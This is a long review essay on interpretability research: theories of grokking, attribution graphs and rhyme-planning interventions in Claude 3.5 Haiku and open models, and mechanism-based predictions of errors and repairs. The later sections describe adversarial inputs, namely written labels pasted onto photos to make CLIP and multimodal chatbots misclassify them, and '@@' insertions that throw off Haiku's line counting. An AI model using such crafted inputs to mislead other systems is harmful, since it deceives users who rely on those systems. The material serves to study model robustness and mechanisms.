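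Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, make a stronger claim against the theory, arguing that weight decay and shrinking parameter norms are not the primary explanations of grokking. They trained a new network to imitate the output probabilities of one that had already grokked a related task. The new network generalised from 20% of the data, which they consider below the critical size, even without weight decay and while its parameter norm increased. However, it received a full set of probabilities for each example instead of a single answer, so it had much more information than the number of examples suggests.

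Their threshold is also doubtful. They put it at about 25% of all sums because networks trained on fewer did not grok in runs of up to 30,000 steps. The network that stayed near 55% accuracy in the DeepMind experiments was trained on only 12% of the sums, yet it generalised fully after about 18 million epochs. A network that doesn't generalise within a fixed number of steps may have too little data or may just need more time, and many reported thresholds don't distinguish between the two.

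### Rival theories

Several other explanations of grokking existed when Varma's team made their predictions. Their implications for ungrokking are as follows:

| Proposed cause of grokking | Does it predict ungrokking? |
|---|---|
| The network slowly finds a good representation of the numbers | No, because it already has the representation when the data shrink |
| Spikes in the training loss, or "slingshots", move the network to a better solution | It makes no prediction about removing data |
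| The weights start out too large and take a long time to shrink to a suitable size | It makes no prediction about removing data |
| The network wanders at random among solutions that fit the training data | Only if it can also wander away from a general solution |

The random-walk theory can partly explain why a network would lose its general solution when trained on fewer examples. More wrong solutions fit a smaller dataset, so a network moving at random among solutions would be more likely to end up in one. But that network should also sometimes lose its general solution while training on all the data, and the theory doesn't explain why there would be a sharp threshold. The smooth progress that Nanda and colleagues measured before grokking already counted against it.

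Later theories come closer. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) shares the idea that weight decay moves a network from a costly solution to a cheaper one, and works out how long this takes. Under ordinary gradient descent, weight decay shrinks the weights by a constant fraction at each step, so the delay should be proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\,\log\frac{\lVert\theta_{\text{mem}}\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta_{\text{post}}\rVert^2}$$

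where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay, and the two norms are those of the network after memorising and after generalising. Doubling weight decay should therefore halve the delay. In 293 runs on three tasks, the delay varied as predicted with weight decay ($R^2 = 0.97$), the learning rate ($R^2 = 0.92$) and the ratio of norms (correlation 0.91). That stronger weight decay speeds up grokking was already known, so the novel part is the form of the relation. The formula takes for granted that the general solution has the smaller norm. It predicts ungrokking only if one adds the efficiency theory's claim that this reverses on small datasets, and it gives an infinite delay when weight decay is zero.

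*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* explains grokking without weight decay, in a much simpler learner. Each input has one weak feature that gives the right answer and $d$ features that are pure noise. If the number of examples $n$ is smaller than $d$, the learner can fit all the examples using the noise features, and its test accuracy ends at chance level, 50%. If $n$ is larger, the learner can quickly fit most of the examples using noise, but not all of them. It then slowly learns the weak feature, which produces the delay in generalization.

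The paper's equations also imply a form of ungrokking. When $n$ is smaller than $d$ and the noise features have settled, the strength $\theta$ of the useful feature changes at the rate

$$\dot\theta = -2\lambda\theta$$

If most of the examples are removed after the learner has found the useful feature, the feature fades to nothing under any positive weight decay $\lambda$, and the size of $\lambda$ affects only the speed, just as the efficiency theory predicts. This agreement is not very surprising, because in both accounts weight decay favours the solution with smaller weights. If $\lambda$ is zero, however, $\theta$ doesn't change, so there is no ungrokking. The extended efficiency theory predicts ungrokking in this case too, so taking networks that grokked without weight decay and retraining them on fewer examples could help to decide between the two accounts.

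Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* that a network groks if the set of weights with low training loss only partly overlaps the set with low test loss, and training enters the overlap late. They tested this on addition modulo 97 by keeping mirror-image sums, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3, together in either the training set or the test set. The training set still contained half of all sums, but the network did not grok in any of ten runs. Grokking gradually returned as the share of pairs kept together fell towards 70%, compared with about 50% in a random split.

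Tian and colleagues conclude that a threshold in dataset size is an incomplete explanation, and they are right that the raw number of examples is not the deciding factor. Under a random division, about half of the test sums have their mirror image in the training set, and the training set covers about 3,540 different sums if order is ignored. Keeping mirror images in the same set reduces this to about 2,380. The result can be reconciled with the efficiency theory, since a circuit that ignores order can memorise both versions of a sum almost as easily as one. That would raise the critical size, measured in raw examples. But this explanation came after the result, and the theory had no rule beforehand for how to count examples. As with other thresholds, the networks might also have generalised with far longer training.

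Two other signals of grokking appeared in the same runs, although the networks never generalised. The loss spiked, so slingshots are not sufficient for grokking. Some frequencies also became stronger than others, though much less so than in networks that grok. This would have looked like progress to someone tracking the rotation algorithm. The overlap theory permits ungrokking, because with fewer examples, more weights fit the training set but not the test set. It doesn't explain why training would leave the overlap when the loss there is already low, or why weight decay should not affect the outcome.

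Two other rival explanations emphasise the composition of the data. *Grokking Explained* (2025) attributes grokking to differences between the training and test distributions. It finds grokking in datasets of various sizes, though more strongly in small ones, and its explanation doesn't imply a critical size. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) holds that weight decay makes a network treat nearby inputs alike, so correct answers spread from training examples to their neighbours. On this account, the arrangement of the training data can limit the test accuracy that grokking reaches. The efficiency theory is therefore not the only explanation for intermediate accuracy, but it attributes this to a balance between two circuits rather than to gaps in the data.

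Varma and colleagues published their predictions and results together, so the claim that the predictions came first rests on their word. They developed the theory from observations of grokking, and nobody had reported ungrokking, so that result did not shape the theory. Rival theories at the time did not predict a sharp loss of generalisation that is independent of weight decay, but at least one later theory implies it. The Tsinghua group independently found thresholds and semi-grokking in networks of other sizes, on the same main task. The strongest evidence for the theory is the retraining result, which only one team has obtained, though on ten tasks.

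## Interventions that test for planning in rhymed verse

The experiments described so far compared networks trained in different ways. Retraining a large commercial model for every hypothesis would cost too much, so researchers usually change its activations while it runs. A team at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from 2024, to find out how it writes rhymes. Because a language model produces one token at a time, it might write a line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. The team found signs that Haiku has candidate rhymes ready before it begins the line, and tested this by changing the activations that represent them. In 2026, researchers published similar tests on models that anyone can download. Their conclusions seem to contradict one another, largely because they define planning differently.

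### How to build an attribution graph

The evidence began with an attribution graph, which maps which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one.

They start by replacing the MLPs, whose neurons mostly respond to several unrelated things, with something easier to interpret. The replacement is a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It takes the activations that go into the MLPs and estimates what comes out, using a few active features from a large set. A feature in one layer can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one, so the estimate for layer $\ell$ is

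$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ lists how active each feature of layer $\ell'$ is, and the matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ turns those activations into contributions to layer $\ell$. Training penalises errors in the estimate. It also penalises feature activity, which keeps most features at zero. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

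A model that runs on these estimates is only a rough copy of the original. In a test on a smaller model with 18 layers, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of passages. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the copy separately for each prompt. They add error nodes, which supply the difference between each real MLP output and its estimate, and fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Because the error nodes supply whatever the features miss, this match is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

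With attention fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

If a source feature $s$ has an activation of 2 and the weight from it to a target feature $t$ is 0.3, it contributes 0.6 to $t$. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input, so researchers can trace an output word's score back to its sources.

The full graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt. Pruning the least influential parts typically removes nine tenths of the nodes while losing 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links remain. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature, label it, and group similar features by hand. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), this takes a few hours for a prompt of a few dozen words.

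Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In a simplified graph of the model's computation, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by intervening in the model itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the features for naming a capital. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento".

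Even a good graph leaves much unexplained, including the error nodes, which nobody can interpret. Because attention is fixed, the graph shows what information a head moved between positions but not why the head attended where it did. It therefore misses any mechanism that works by redirecting attention. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and describe the published cases as a biased sample of successes.

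### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected to find that Haiku improvised, with information about rhyme and meaning taking separate paths and combining only when the model reached the last word. Anthropic reports that the team had set out to show that Haiku did not plan.

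Tracing the graph back from "rabbit" led to the line break before the second line. There, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then helped produce that word at the end of the line, after six other words.

The team then changed these features in the original model and let it write:

- When they suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit".
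- When they also injected a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem, the line ended in "green", although this doesn't rhyme with "grab it".
- The switch to "green" worked only when they made it at the line break. They tried other tokens and saw no effect.
- A separate graph for the word "like" showed that the "rabbit" features also promoted features for comparisons. Suppressing "rabbit" changed these middle words to ones that suited "habit".

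To test whether this generalized, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems. The next line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. After a first line about the moon's "gentle light", Haiku originally ended the next line with "night". Injecting "green" led it to write of a meadow's "verdant green", and injecting "rabbit" led to a "lone white rabbit". Other results were clumsier, such as a line about a bot that "tried to be helpful and green". One of the "rabbit" successes printed in the paper ends in "hare", so the count may have included near misses.

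The 70% figure measures how often Haiku follows a plan that researchers have inserted, not how often it plans on its own. On the latter, Lindsey and colleagues say only that they found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, the transcoder may have missed the features, or the model may not have planned.

### What the interventions predicted

The discovery of planning contradicted what the team expected. The prediction, made after that discovery, was that if the features at the line break were a plan, changing them would change the whole line to suit the new ending. The team's original expectation makes it less likely that they found planning because they were looking for it. They also say they fixed the labels and groupings of features before measuring the effects of any intervention.

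Even so, the interventions are only partly independent of the graph used to choose them. The researchers built the graph by tracing back from "rabbit", so it identifies features that make "rabbit" more likely in the corrected copy. If suppressing those features in the original model makes the word less likely, that mainly shows that the copy resembles the original in this respect. Both steps also use features defined by the transcoder. If the feature labelled "rabbit" really represented small animals that eat carrots, the graph would contain the same link and suppressing the feature would still make "rabbit" less likely, so the test would not expose the mistake.

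The intervention method also guarantees some agreement between the results and the graph. Lindsey and colleagues held activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so the effects on other features within those layers must match the graph's direct links. They acknowledge this and give the most weight to changes in the model's output.

Other results were less predictable from the graph, which was built from one poem with a fixed text and so could not establish what Haiku would write in 25 others. The "green" feature came from a different poem. The result with "green" also shows that the line break holds more than a rhyme sound, because a model using only the sound of "grab it" would not end the line with "green". The changes to the middle of the line matter most, because a model that improvises until the last word should leave "like a starving" unchanged when researchers change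 the rhyme.

The interventions worked only at the line break, which is partly informative. The "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only there, so there was little to suppress elsewhere. Adding the "green" feature could have worked at any position, so its failure elsewhere is informative.

### Tests on open models

Only Anthropic can inspect Haiku's activations, so nobody else can repeat the experiment on that model. The later studies used open models, and two of these studies separate planning into two parts. In forward planning, activations at an early position influence which word appears later. In backward planning, those activations also influence the words in between, so that the text leads up to the chosen word.

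In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, using a simpler kind of steering that needs no transcoder. For each of ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "night", they collected 85 first lines and averaged the model's activations at one position near the end of the line. The steering vector for changing one rhyme into another is the difference between the two families' averages, multiplied by 1.5. They added this vector at a single token and let the model write the second line.

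Steering in this way at the last word of the first line could push every model towards a new rhyme. In most models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as a correct rhyme did without steering. These rates are somewhat optimistic because the team used whichever layer and position worked best for each pair of rhymes. Steering at the line break, where Lindsey and colleagues had found the plan in Haiku, had a pronounced effect only in Google's Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

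Changing the rhyme at the end of the line does not by itself show planning. Replacing "-ick" with "-ain" in the activations at "brick" is much like changing the word in the prompt. It would change the rhyme just as easily in a model that improvised, using the information at "brick" only when it needed a rhyme. Maar and colleagues therefore also needed to test the words between "brick" and the final word.

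Researchers removed the last word from second lines that a model had written and asked the same model to complete them without seeing the first line. If the model had been preparing for a rhyme, the remaining words should make that rhyme more likely. After a line ending in "brick", Gemma2 9B wrote that a house stood for years "enduring every trick". When steered towards "-ain", it wrote "enduring sun and rain". The words "sun and" suggest "rain" even without the first line. In all 23 models, the completions had the intended rhyme more often than chance, and lines written under steering favoured the new rhyme about as strongly as ordinary lines favoured the original one.

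This supports backward planning in a broad range of models, with a method very different from the original. However, these models seem to plan for a sound more than for a specific word. When the team tried to steer between "night" and "light", the probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. They suggest that planning for specific words may need a larger model.

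Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, reached a much narrower conclusion. They searched 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families for a position that both holds information about the coming rhyme and controls it. Linear probes could predict the rhyme word from activations at the line break. In the largest model of each family, these line-break probes clearly outperformed probes at the first word of the second line.

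The next experiment used activation patching. It copied activations from a run on a line ending in "fear" into a run on the same line ending in "fright". In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break at layer 33 produced a rhyme for the new word in 63% of samples. In every other model, the rate at the line break was close to zero, while patching the last word usually worked. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and the confidence interval for the 63% runs from 48% to 78%, but the difference between models is large enough to hold despite this uncertainty.

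In Gemma-3-27B, influence over the rhyme passes from the line's last word to the line break at around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced this to five attention heads. When they altered only the information these heads carry from the last word to the line break, the model produced the new rhyme in 57% of samples, which was 90% of the effect of patching everything at the line break. Altering randomly chosen sets of heads had no effect.

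The successful probes in the other models are a reminder that activations can contain information that the model doesn't use. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give another example in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence about a new animal. In some models, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well. They replaced the activations there, at every layer, with those from a prompt that led to a different animal. The second animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases.

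Hanna and Ameisen used feature circuits similar to Anthropic's to study Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They found planning over very short distances. Given a description of someone who handles financial records, the largest model activated features for "accountant" before choosing "an" over "a". When they suppressed such features, the model became less likely to choose "an" where it was needed.

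In couplets, the same models behaved more as Anthropic had expected Haiku to behave, improvising the rhyme near the end of the line. Features that detect the approaching end of the second line make the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme. Strengthening these features near the start of the second line made most of the models rhyme more than two tokens early, and suppressing them usually prevented the rhyme.

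Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the final rhyme in about 40% of cases in the larger models. It also changed the words in between, but those changes did not help the model reach the new rhyme. While the team kept steering towards that rhyme, the model was no more likely to reach it from a line written for it than from the original line. In a few exceptions, a feature for "night" seemed to prepare the phrase "in the night".

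This appears to contradict Maar and colleagues, who also studied Qwen3 models and found backward planning, but the two tests differ in sensitivity. Maar and colleagues tested whether a line favours its rhyme more than chance, so even a weak tendency counts. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a line written for a new rhyme leads to that rhyme better than a line written for another rhyme does, which could easily miss a weak tendency. Their larger models did show a tendency in the expected direction. Both studies found that planning becomes stronger as models grow.

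In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's finding using transcoders for two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and reported a successful replication in the first version. Jacopin suppressed the features for the natural rhyme and injected a feature for another word at each token in turn. With Gemma, the effect was greatest at a single token in 70% of 136 trials. In one of these trials, the probability of "around" rose from about one in 20 million to 46%.

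However, that token was the last one in the prompt, which comes after the line break and immediately before the rhyme word. Jacopin had chosen features whose output most directly promotes a particular word. Injecting such a feature just before the model chooses a word should make that word more likely whether or not the model plans, so the result provides little evidence about planning. Jacopin revised the paper in July 2026 and reported that further experiments had found no causal effect of the line break in either model. The 70% also measures something different from Anthropic's 70%, which is the share of lines that ended in the injected word.

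| Study | Models | Where a change redirected the rhyme | Did the middle of the line lead up to the new rhyme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | Yes, in the examples shown |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models | Last word in all; line break mainly in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B | Yes, more than chance |
| Ma and Rui | 14 open models | Last word in most; line break in Gemma-3-27B only | Not measured |
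| Hanna and Ameisen | Five Qwen-3 models | End of the first line, in larger models | Rarely |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | Token just before the rhyme | Main test fixed the middle of the line |

### Why steering and patching can disagree

Maar and colleagues used steering and found planning in every model they tested, while Ma and Rui used patching and found it in only one. Their measurements largely agree despite the different methods. Ma and Rui repeated their main comparison with steering on the largest model of each family and got the same pattern. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break worked well in Gemma3 27B but not in the Qwen3 or Llama models. It also worked well in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not study. The two groups disagree about whether a model is planning if it keeps its rhyme information at the last word of the first line. The location of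 the information cannot settle this, and the words in the middle of the second line are better evidence.

Patching and steering can give different results. Patching inserts activations that the model produced on another prompt, so their strength is natural, but they also carry every other difference between the prompts. Steering changes activations along a single direction, at a strength the experimenter chooses.

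A made-up example shows why steering strength matters. Suppose a model stores its rhyme in two places, the last word and the line break, and adds their scores. It keeps the old rhyme if the total is positive and switches to the new one if the total is negative. The last word scores +3 and the line break +1, for a total of +4. Patching the line break changes its score from +1 to −1, a difference of −2, so the total falls to +2 and the old rhyme stays. Steering with 1.5 times that difference lowers the total only to +1, but steering with three times the difference lowers it to −2, and the rhyme changes. A researcher who patched would conclude that the line break doesn't control the rhyme, while one who steered hard would conclude that it does. The same mechanism produces both results, because the line break affects the rhyme but doesn't usually determine it.

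Intervention strength may explain a difference within Ma and Rui's results. In Gemma-3-27B, patching at the line break changed the rhyme in at most 63% of samples, while steering there at 1.5 times the natural difference changed it in 85% to 95%. The two experiments also used different prompts, so strength may not be the only reason. Other studies used stronger interventions. Hanna and Ameisen, for instance, multiplied the new rhyme features by seven.

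The results of the two methods differed more in Jacopin's experiments. Patching the last token of the prompt greatly reduced the score of the word the model would have chosen but never produced the target, whereas injecting a single feature often made the target much more likely. Jacopin at first took this to mean that only transcoder features can reveal planning. The revised paper limits the claim to the six other methods it tried, since Maar and colleagues had redirected rhymes with simple averages. A more likely explanation is that the patch brought in the context of a different sentence, while the injected feature did little except promote one word.

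Successful steering shows that the rest of the model can respond to a direction, and successful patching shows that the natural difference between two prompts at one position is enough to change the output. Testing whether the model normally needs that position requires blocking it. Maar and colleagues did this in Gemma3 27B by preventing later tokens from attending to the line's last word, the line break, or both. The model still rhymed well when either one was blocked and failed only when both were. So even in the open model with the best evidence for a plan at the line break, the line break is only one of two sources the model can use to rhyme.

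Anthropic says it predicted that changing the plan would redirect Haiku's line before testing this, but no dated record confirms the order. The graph made it almost certain that suppressing "rabbit" would make the word less likely, but the team had not used the 25 other poems to build the graph. The middle of the line also changed, which counts against the main rival explanation, improvisation, because it predicts no change there. No one outside Anthropic has tested Haiku. Among the later studies, Hanna and Ameisen's came partly from Anthropic, and *What's the Plan?* shares an author, Callum McDougall, with the Haiku study. Ma and Rui at Stanford worked separately, as did Jacopin. The later tests used different models, data and mostly different methods. They support a causal role for the line break in two Gemma models and some preparation for the rhyme in many more, but they do not show that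 all language models share a single mechanism.

### Predicting which feature will matter

In the rhyme study, researchers used the graph to form an explanation and interventions to test it. Researchers can also use links between features to predict the result of an untried intervention. Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner describe an attempt to do this in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), whose contents are meant to be read like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

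Researchers began with two features that looked almost identical. Both responded to text about the colour green and promoted the word "green". But when a model answered a question about the colour of grass, suppressing one changed its answer to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The researchers then looked at which later features each one tends to activate, averaged over many texts. The feature that changed the answer was linked to naming colours, and the other was linked to hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours on web pages.

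This suggested that the apparently useless feature should matter for a question about hex codes. When the team asked for the hex value of green and suppressed that feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). The usual descriptions of the two features gave no reason to expect this, and a general loss of ability would not explain why the model gave the correct code for a different colour.

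They also tried the method on ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, suppressing only one of the features changed the answer to a particular prompt. They asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group without telling it which one had changed the answer. The score is 0 if the right feature comes first and 1 if it comes last, so random guessing would average 0.5. Given only the texts that activate each feature, the model scored 0.457, hardly better than guessing. Adding the words that each feature promotes gave 0.446, and adding the links as well gave 0.355. The links help, but they don't reliably identify the right feature, since ranking it second of four would score 0.33.

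Goel and colleagues report the hex prediction and its result together, again without a dated record. They tested the prediction on a new prompt that was not part of the evidence behind it, and the features' standard descriptions did not predict the result. The same team chose the examples, ran the tests and supplied the features, and the ranking covers only ten groups. Still, the ranking measures how much the links add to the standard descriptions, and the rhyme study included no such comparison.

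## Errors and repairs predicted from a known mechanism

The rhyme experiments changed a model's activations, so anyone who doubts the features or vectors involved can also doubt the results. Researchers who understand a mechanism can sometimes use it to predict ordinary behaviour instead. They may predict that a certain unusual input will make the model fail, or that a certain change will correct a failure, and then check whether the model's answers are right. For example, a model that calls an apple an iPod has made an error, even if researchers misinterpreted the neurons that led them to try that input.

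Correctly predicting a model's errors can be strong evidence for a proposed mechanism, because almost any account of a capable model implies that it will usually be right. But large models also fail for many unrelated reasons, so the strength of the evidence depends largely on how researchers chose the inputs or repairs they report, and on the results for inputs or repairs they had no reason to choose.

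### Labels that override pictures

CLIP, which OpenAI announced in 2021, is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained to match pictures from the internet with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons near the end of the image network that respond to a subject in almost any form. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and a picture of the word "spider". Another, which they call the finance neuron, responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$".

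If later steps treat such a neuron as evidence of a piggy bank, they will do so whether a picture or a piece of writing activated it. A written label should therefore be able to override the appearance of the object it is attached to. The team tested this by mislabelling everyday objects. CLIP identified an apple as an iPod when a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it was attached, and Gizmodo reported that the model was more confident in this answer than in its original one.

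To measure how often such labels work, the team printed a word eight times on each of 1,000 photographs and counted a success only if the model ranked the intended wrong class first. Printing "pizza" on a photograph of a Chihuahua lowered the score for Chihuahua from 17.5% to 1.5%, and pizza scored 83.7%. According to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, the model classified 95% of the photographs as waste containers when the word was "trash", 47% as Siamese cats when it was "meow", and 36% as piggy banks when it was "$$$". The text changed only 7% to 8% of the pixels. Covering part of a picture would hardly ever produce one particular wrong answer out of a thousand, though it could cause mistakes in any model.

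The team chose "trash", "meow" and "$$$" by looking at what activates individual neurons. They found "iPod" and "pizza" by trying class names until some worked, so the neurons contributed little to the famous example of the apple labelled "iPod". According to the list of contributions, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had already noticed that it was learning to read, and he suggested the attacks once the team discovered that it used text to classify images. Anyone who knew this could have guessed that a label would mislead it. The neurons were more useful for finding words that do not name the class, although someone could reasonably have guessed "meow" without them.

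The same reasoning predicts that a correct label should repair mistakes. In *Pixels still beat text*, an outside researcher pasted handwritten class names onto small photographs from a standard test set. CLIP classified 87% of the plain photographs correctly, and 100% once each had the correct name on it.

Later models make this error less often, but many still make it. For *SCAM* (2025), Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues took 1,162 photographs of objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. As a control, they painted over the writing in the colour of the note. The models had to choose between the object and the word, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Across 99 models of CLIP's general type, the writing lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. One of OpenAI's CLIP models fell from 99% to 34%, so it chose the word about two times in three.

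The LLaVA family of chatbots uses that same CLIP model to process images. With the writing present, a version with 7 billion weights fell from 98% to 58%, and one with 34 billion fell from 99% to 85%. The larger language model apparently compensates for some of the weakness in the image network. GPT-4o, from 2024, lost less than 3 points, and Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, lost 8. Networks with the same design scored from 68% to 92% with the writing present, depending on their training data.

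These errors also depend on how the task is worded. CLIP makes far fewer of them when its caption options include one for an apple with a written label on it. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an image network that accepts instructions and was considerably more accurate on labelled pictures when told to ignore text. So the network still represents the object, and the written label overrides it only for some wordings of the task.

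Goh and colleagues left no dated prediction, and they already knew that CLIP could read. They did not use measured misclassifications to choose the words that came from neurons. Damage to the image cannot explain the specific errors, but CLIP's ability to read could explain most of them without reference to neurons. Other groups have confirmed the error with their own photographs and in many other models. Those tests covered only the behaviour, but *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites separate work that traced it to particular attention heads in CLIP's later layers.

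### A miscounted line

A more detailed account should allow more surprising predictions. Emails, old source code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To continue such a text, a language model must predict a line break whenever the next word won't fit, although its input is a sequence of tokens that doesn't state their lengths. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) started from an attribution graph and worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

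In their main example, the lines have at most 50 characters, and the current one reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That is 42 characters, and "aluminum" needs ten more with its space and full stop. Haiku correctly favours a line break, with a probability of 0.79. It gets there in three steps:

1. Attention heads in the first layers add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break.
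2. Other heads, called boundary heads, compare this count with the width of earlier lines to estimate how much room is left.
3. Later features compare the room left with the length of the word that the model is about to write.

Haiku does not store the count as a single quantity that grows. It stores it as a position on a curve that twists through six dimensions. A circle shows why this helps. Place a count of $i$ characters at the angle $i\delta$ and a line width of $k$ at the angle $k\delta$. A head can rotate the count by a further $\varepsilon\delta$ before it compares the two, which gives the score

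$$\cos\big(\delta\,(i + \varepsilon - k)\big)$$

The score is highest when $i = k - \varepsilon$, so the head responds most strongly when $\varepsilon$ characters are left, whatever the line width. If the count and the width were distances along a straight line, the head could only multiply them, and the result would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the edge.

One boundary head can't distinguish all the relevant distances, because its output is about the same with 5 characters left as with 17. After finding the first head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that there were others. The heads come in groups of about three, with a different offset for each head, and their combined output distinguishes the distances.

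Interventions supported this account. Removing the six dimensions made Haiku much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly affected its predictions of other tokens. When the team replaced the activations for a count of 42 characters with the average activations for another count, Haiku's line-break prediction changed accordingly.

The team then looked for text that would disrupt the count without editing the activations directly. The counting heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one. In git diffs, which are records of changes to code, they attend to the symbol "@@" instead, and a line's count may sensibly start after it. If the heads did the same in ordinary prose, adding "@@" should make Haiku lose track of the line's length.

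The researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum example while keeping the line the same length. The heads attended to it as well as to the line break, and the insertion disrupted Haiku's prediction of a new line. As a control, the researchers inserted 180 pairs of characters at the same places. Most had a moderate effect and left a line break as the most likely next token. A few disrupted the prediction substantially, among them "@@", ">>", "}}" and "||", most of which are common in code. Pairs that the heads attended to more also tended to disrupt the prediction more.

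The control shows that an arbitrary odd insertion would not work as well as "@@". However, symbols from code may still make Haiku stop treating the text as neatly wrapped prose. A second experiment makes this explanation less likely. When the team asked Haiku directly which of two lines was shorter, "@@" also caused errors, and Haiku's choice depended on the length of the text after the symbol. A count that restarts at "@@" would produce this pattern, which a general response to code would not explain.

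A mechanism should also suggest repairs. If a well-shaped curve makes line breaks accurate, training that improves the curve should improve the line breaks. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) tested this on another model. A version trained to push its internal counts towards an ideal spiral misplaced line breaks by 7.3 characters on average, compared with 4.6 for a version trained on line breaking itself. Yet the more accurate version had the less ideal curve. Over the full range of counts, the spiral accounted for 19% of the variation in its representation, compared with 34% in the other version's. An accurate count evidently doesn't require this exact geometry.

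Gurnee and colleagues reported the prediction about "@@" together with its result. They chose the symbol because of where the heads attended in code, before they knew its effect on line breaks, but they did not predict the other disruptive pairs. The comparison task counts against the most obvious rival explanation. The same team ran all the tests of the illusion on one model and tested all 180 pairs in a single prompt. Outside the company, T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* found features in open models that respond to particular ranges of line positions, which supports the first part of the mechanism but not the predicted error.

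### Rescuing answers that come too late

Other predictions concern repairs to errors a model already makes. To complete "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", a model has to find John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. Models often fail at such questions even when they can answer each half separately. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied why this happens in six open models with 7 to 70 billion weights.

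The researchers copied activations from the question into an unrelated prompt that asks the model to describe what they represent. The model could often describe John Lennon from early-layer activations at the word "Imagine". The final answer usually appeared later, at the last word of the question. The model therefore identifies Lennon first and then finds the answer, in different layers.

This order suggests how the process can fail. A model looks up facts in particular layers, so if it identifies John Lennon only after the layers that hold the fact about his wife, it cannot go back to them. The timings only modestly support this idea. In four of the six models, the intermediate answer (Lennon in this example) appeared in later layers when the model got the question wrong than when it got it right, and the difference was clear in some of those four. In the other two models, it appeared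 slightly earlier when the model was wrong.

The explanation predicts a repair, which Biran and colleagues call back-patching. They copied the activations at one position in a later layer into the same position in an earlier layer and let the model continue from there. This gives the model a second pass through layers it has already used, this time with the first step complete. On questions the model had answered wrongly despite knowing both facts, back-patching could correct between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position.

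These figures count a question as rescued if *any* choice of layers produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers offers

$$\frac{32 \times 31}{2} = 496$$

ways to choose a later layer and an earlier one. If each had a chance of only one in a thousand of producing the right answer by luck, and the attempts were independent, then $1 - 0.999^{496}$, or 39%, of the questions would be rescued. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the attempts are far from independent, and a random disturbance would seldom produce the right name. Still, the example shows that a rescue rate of 40% could mean much less than it appears to. For the same reason, it is not informative that back-patching "kept" every correct answer correct. At least one of several hundred small changes would almost certainly leave a correct answer alone.

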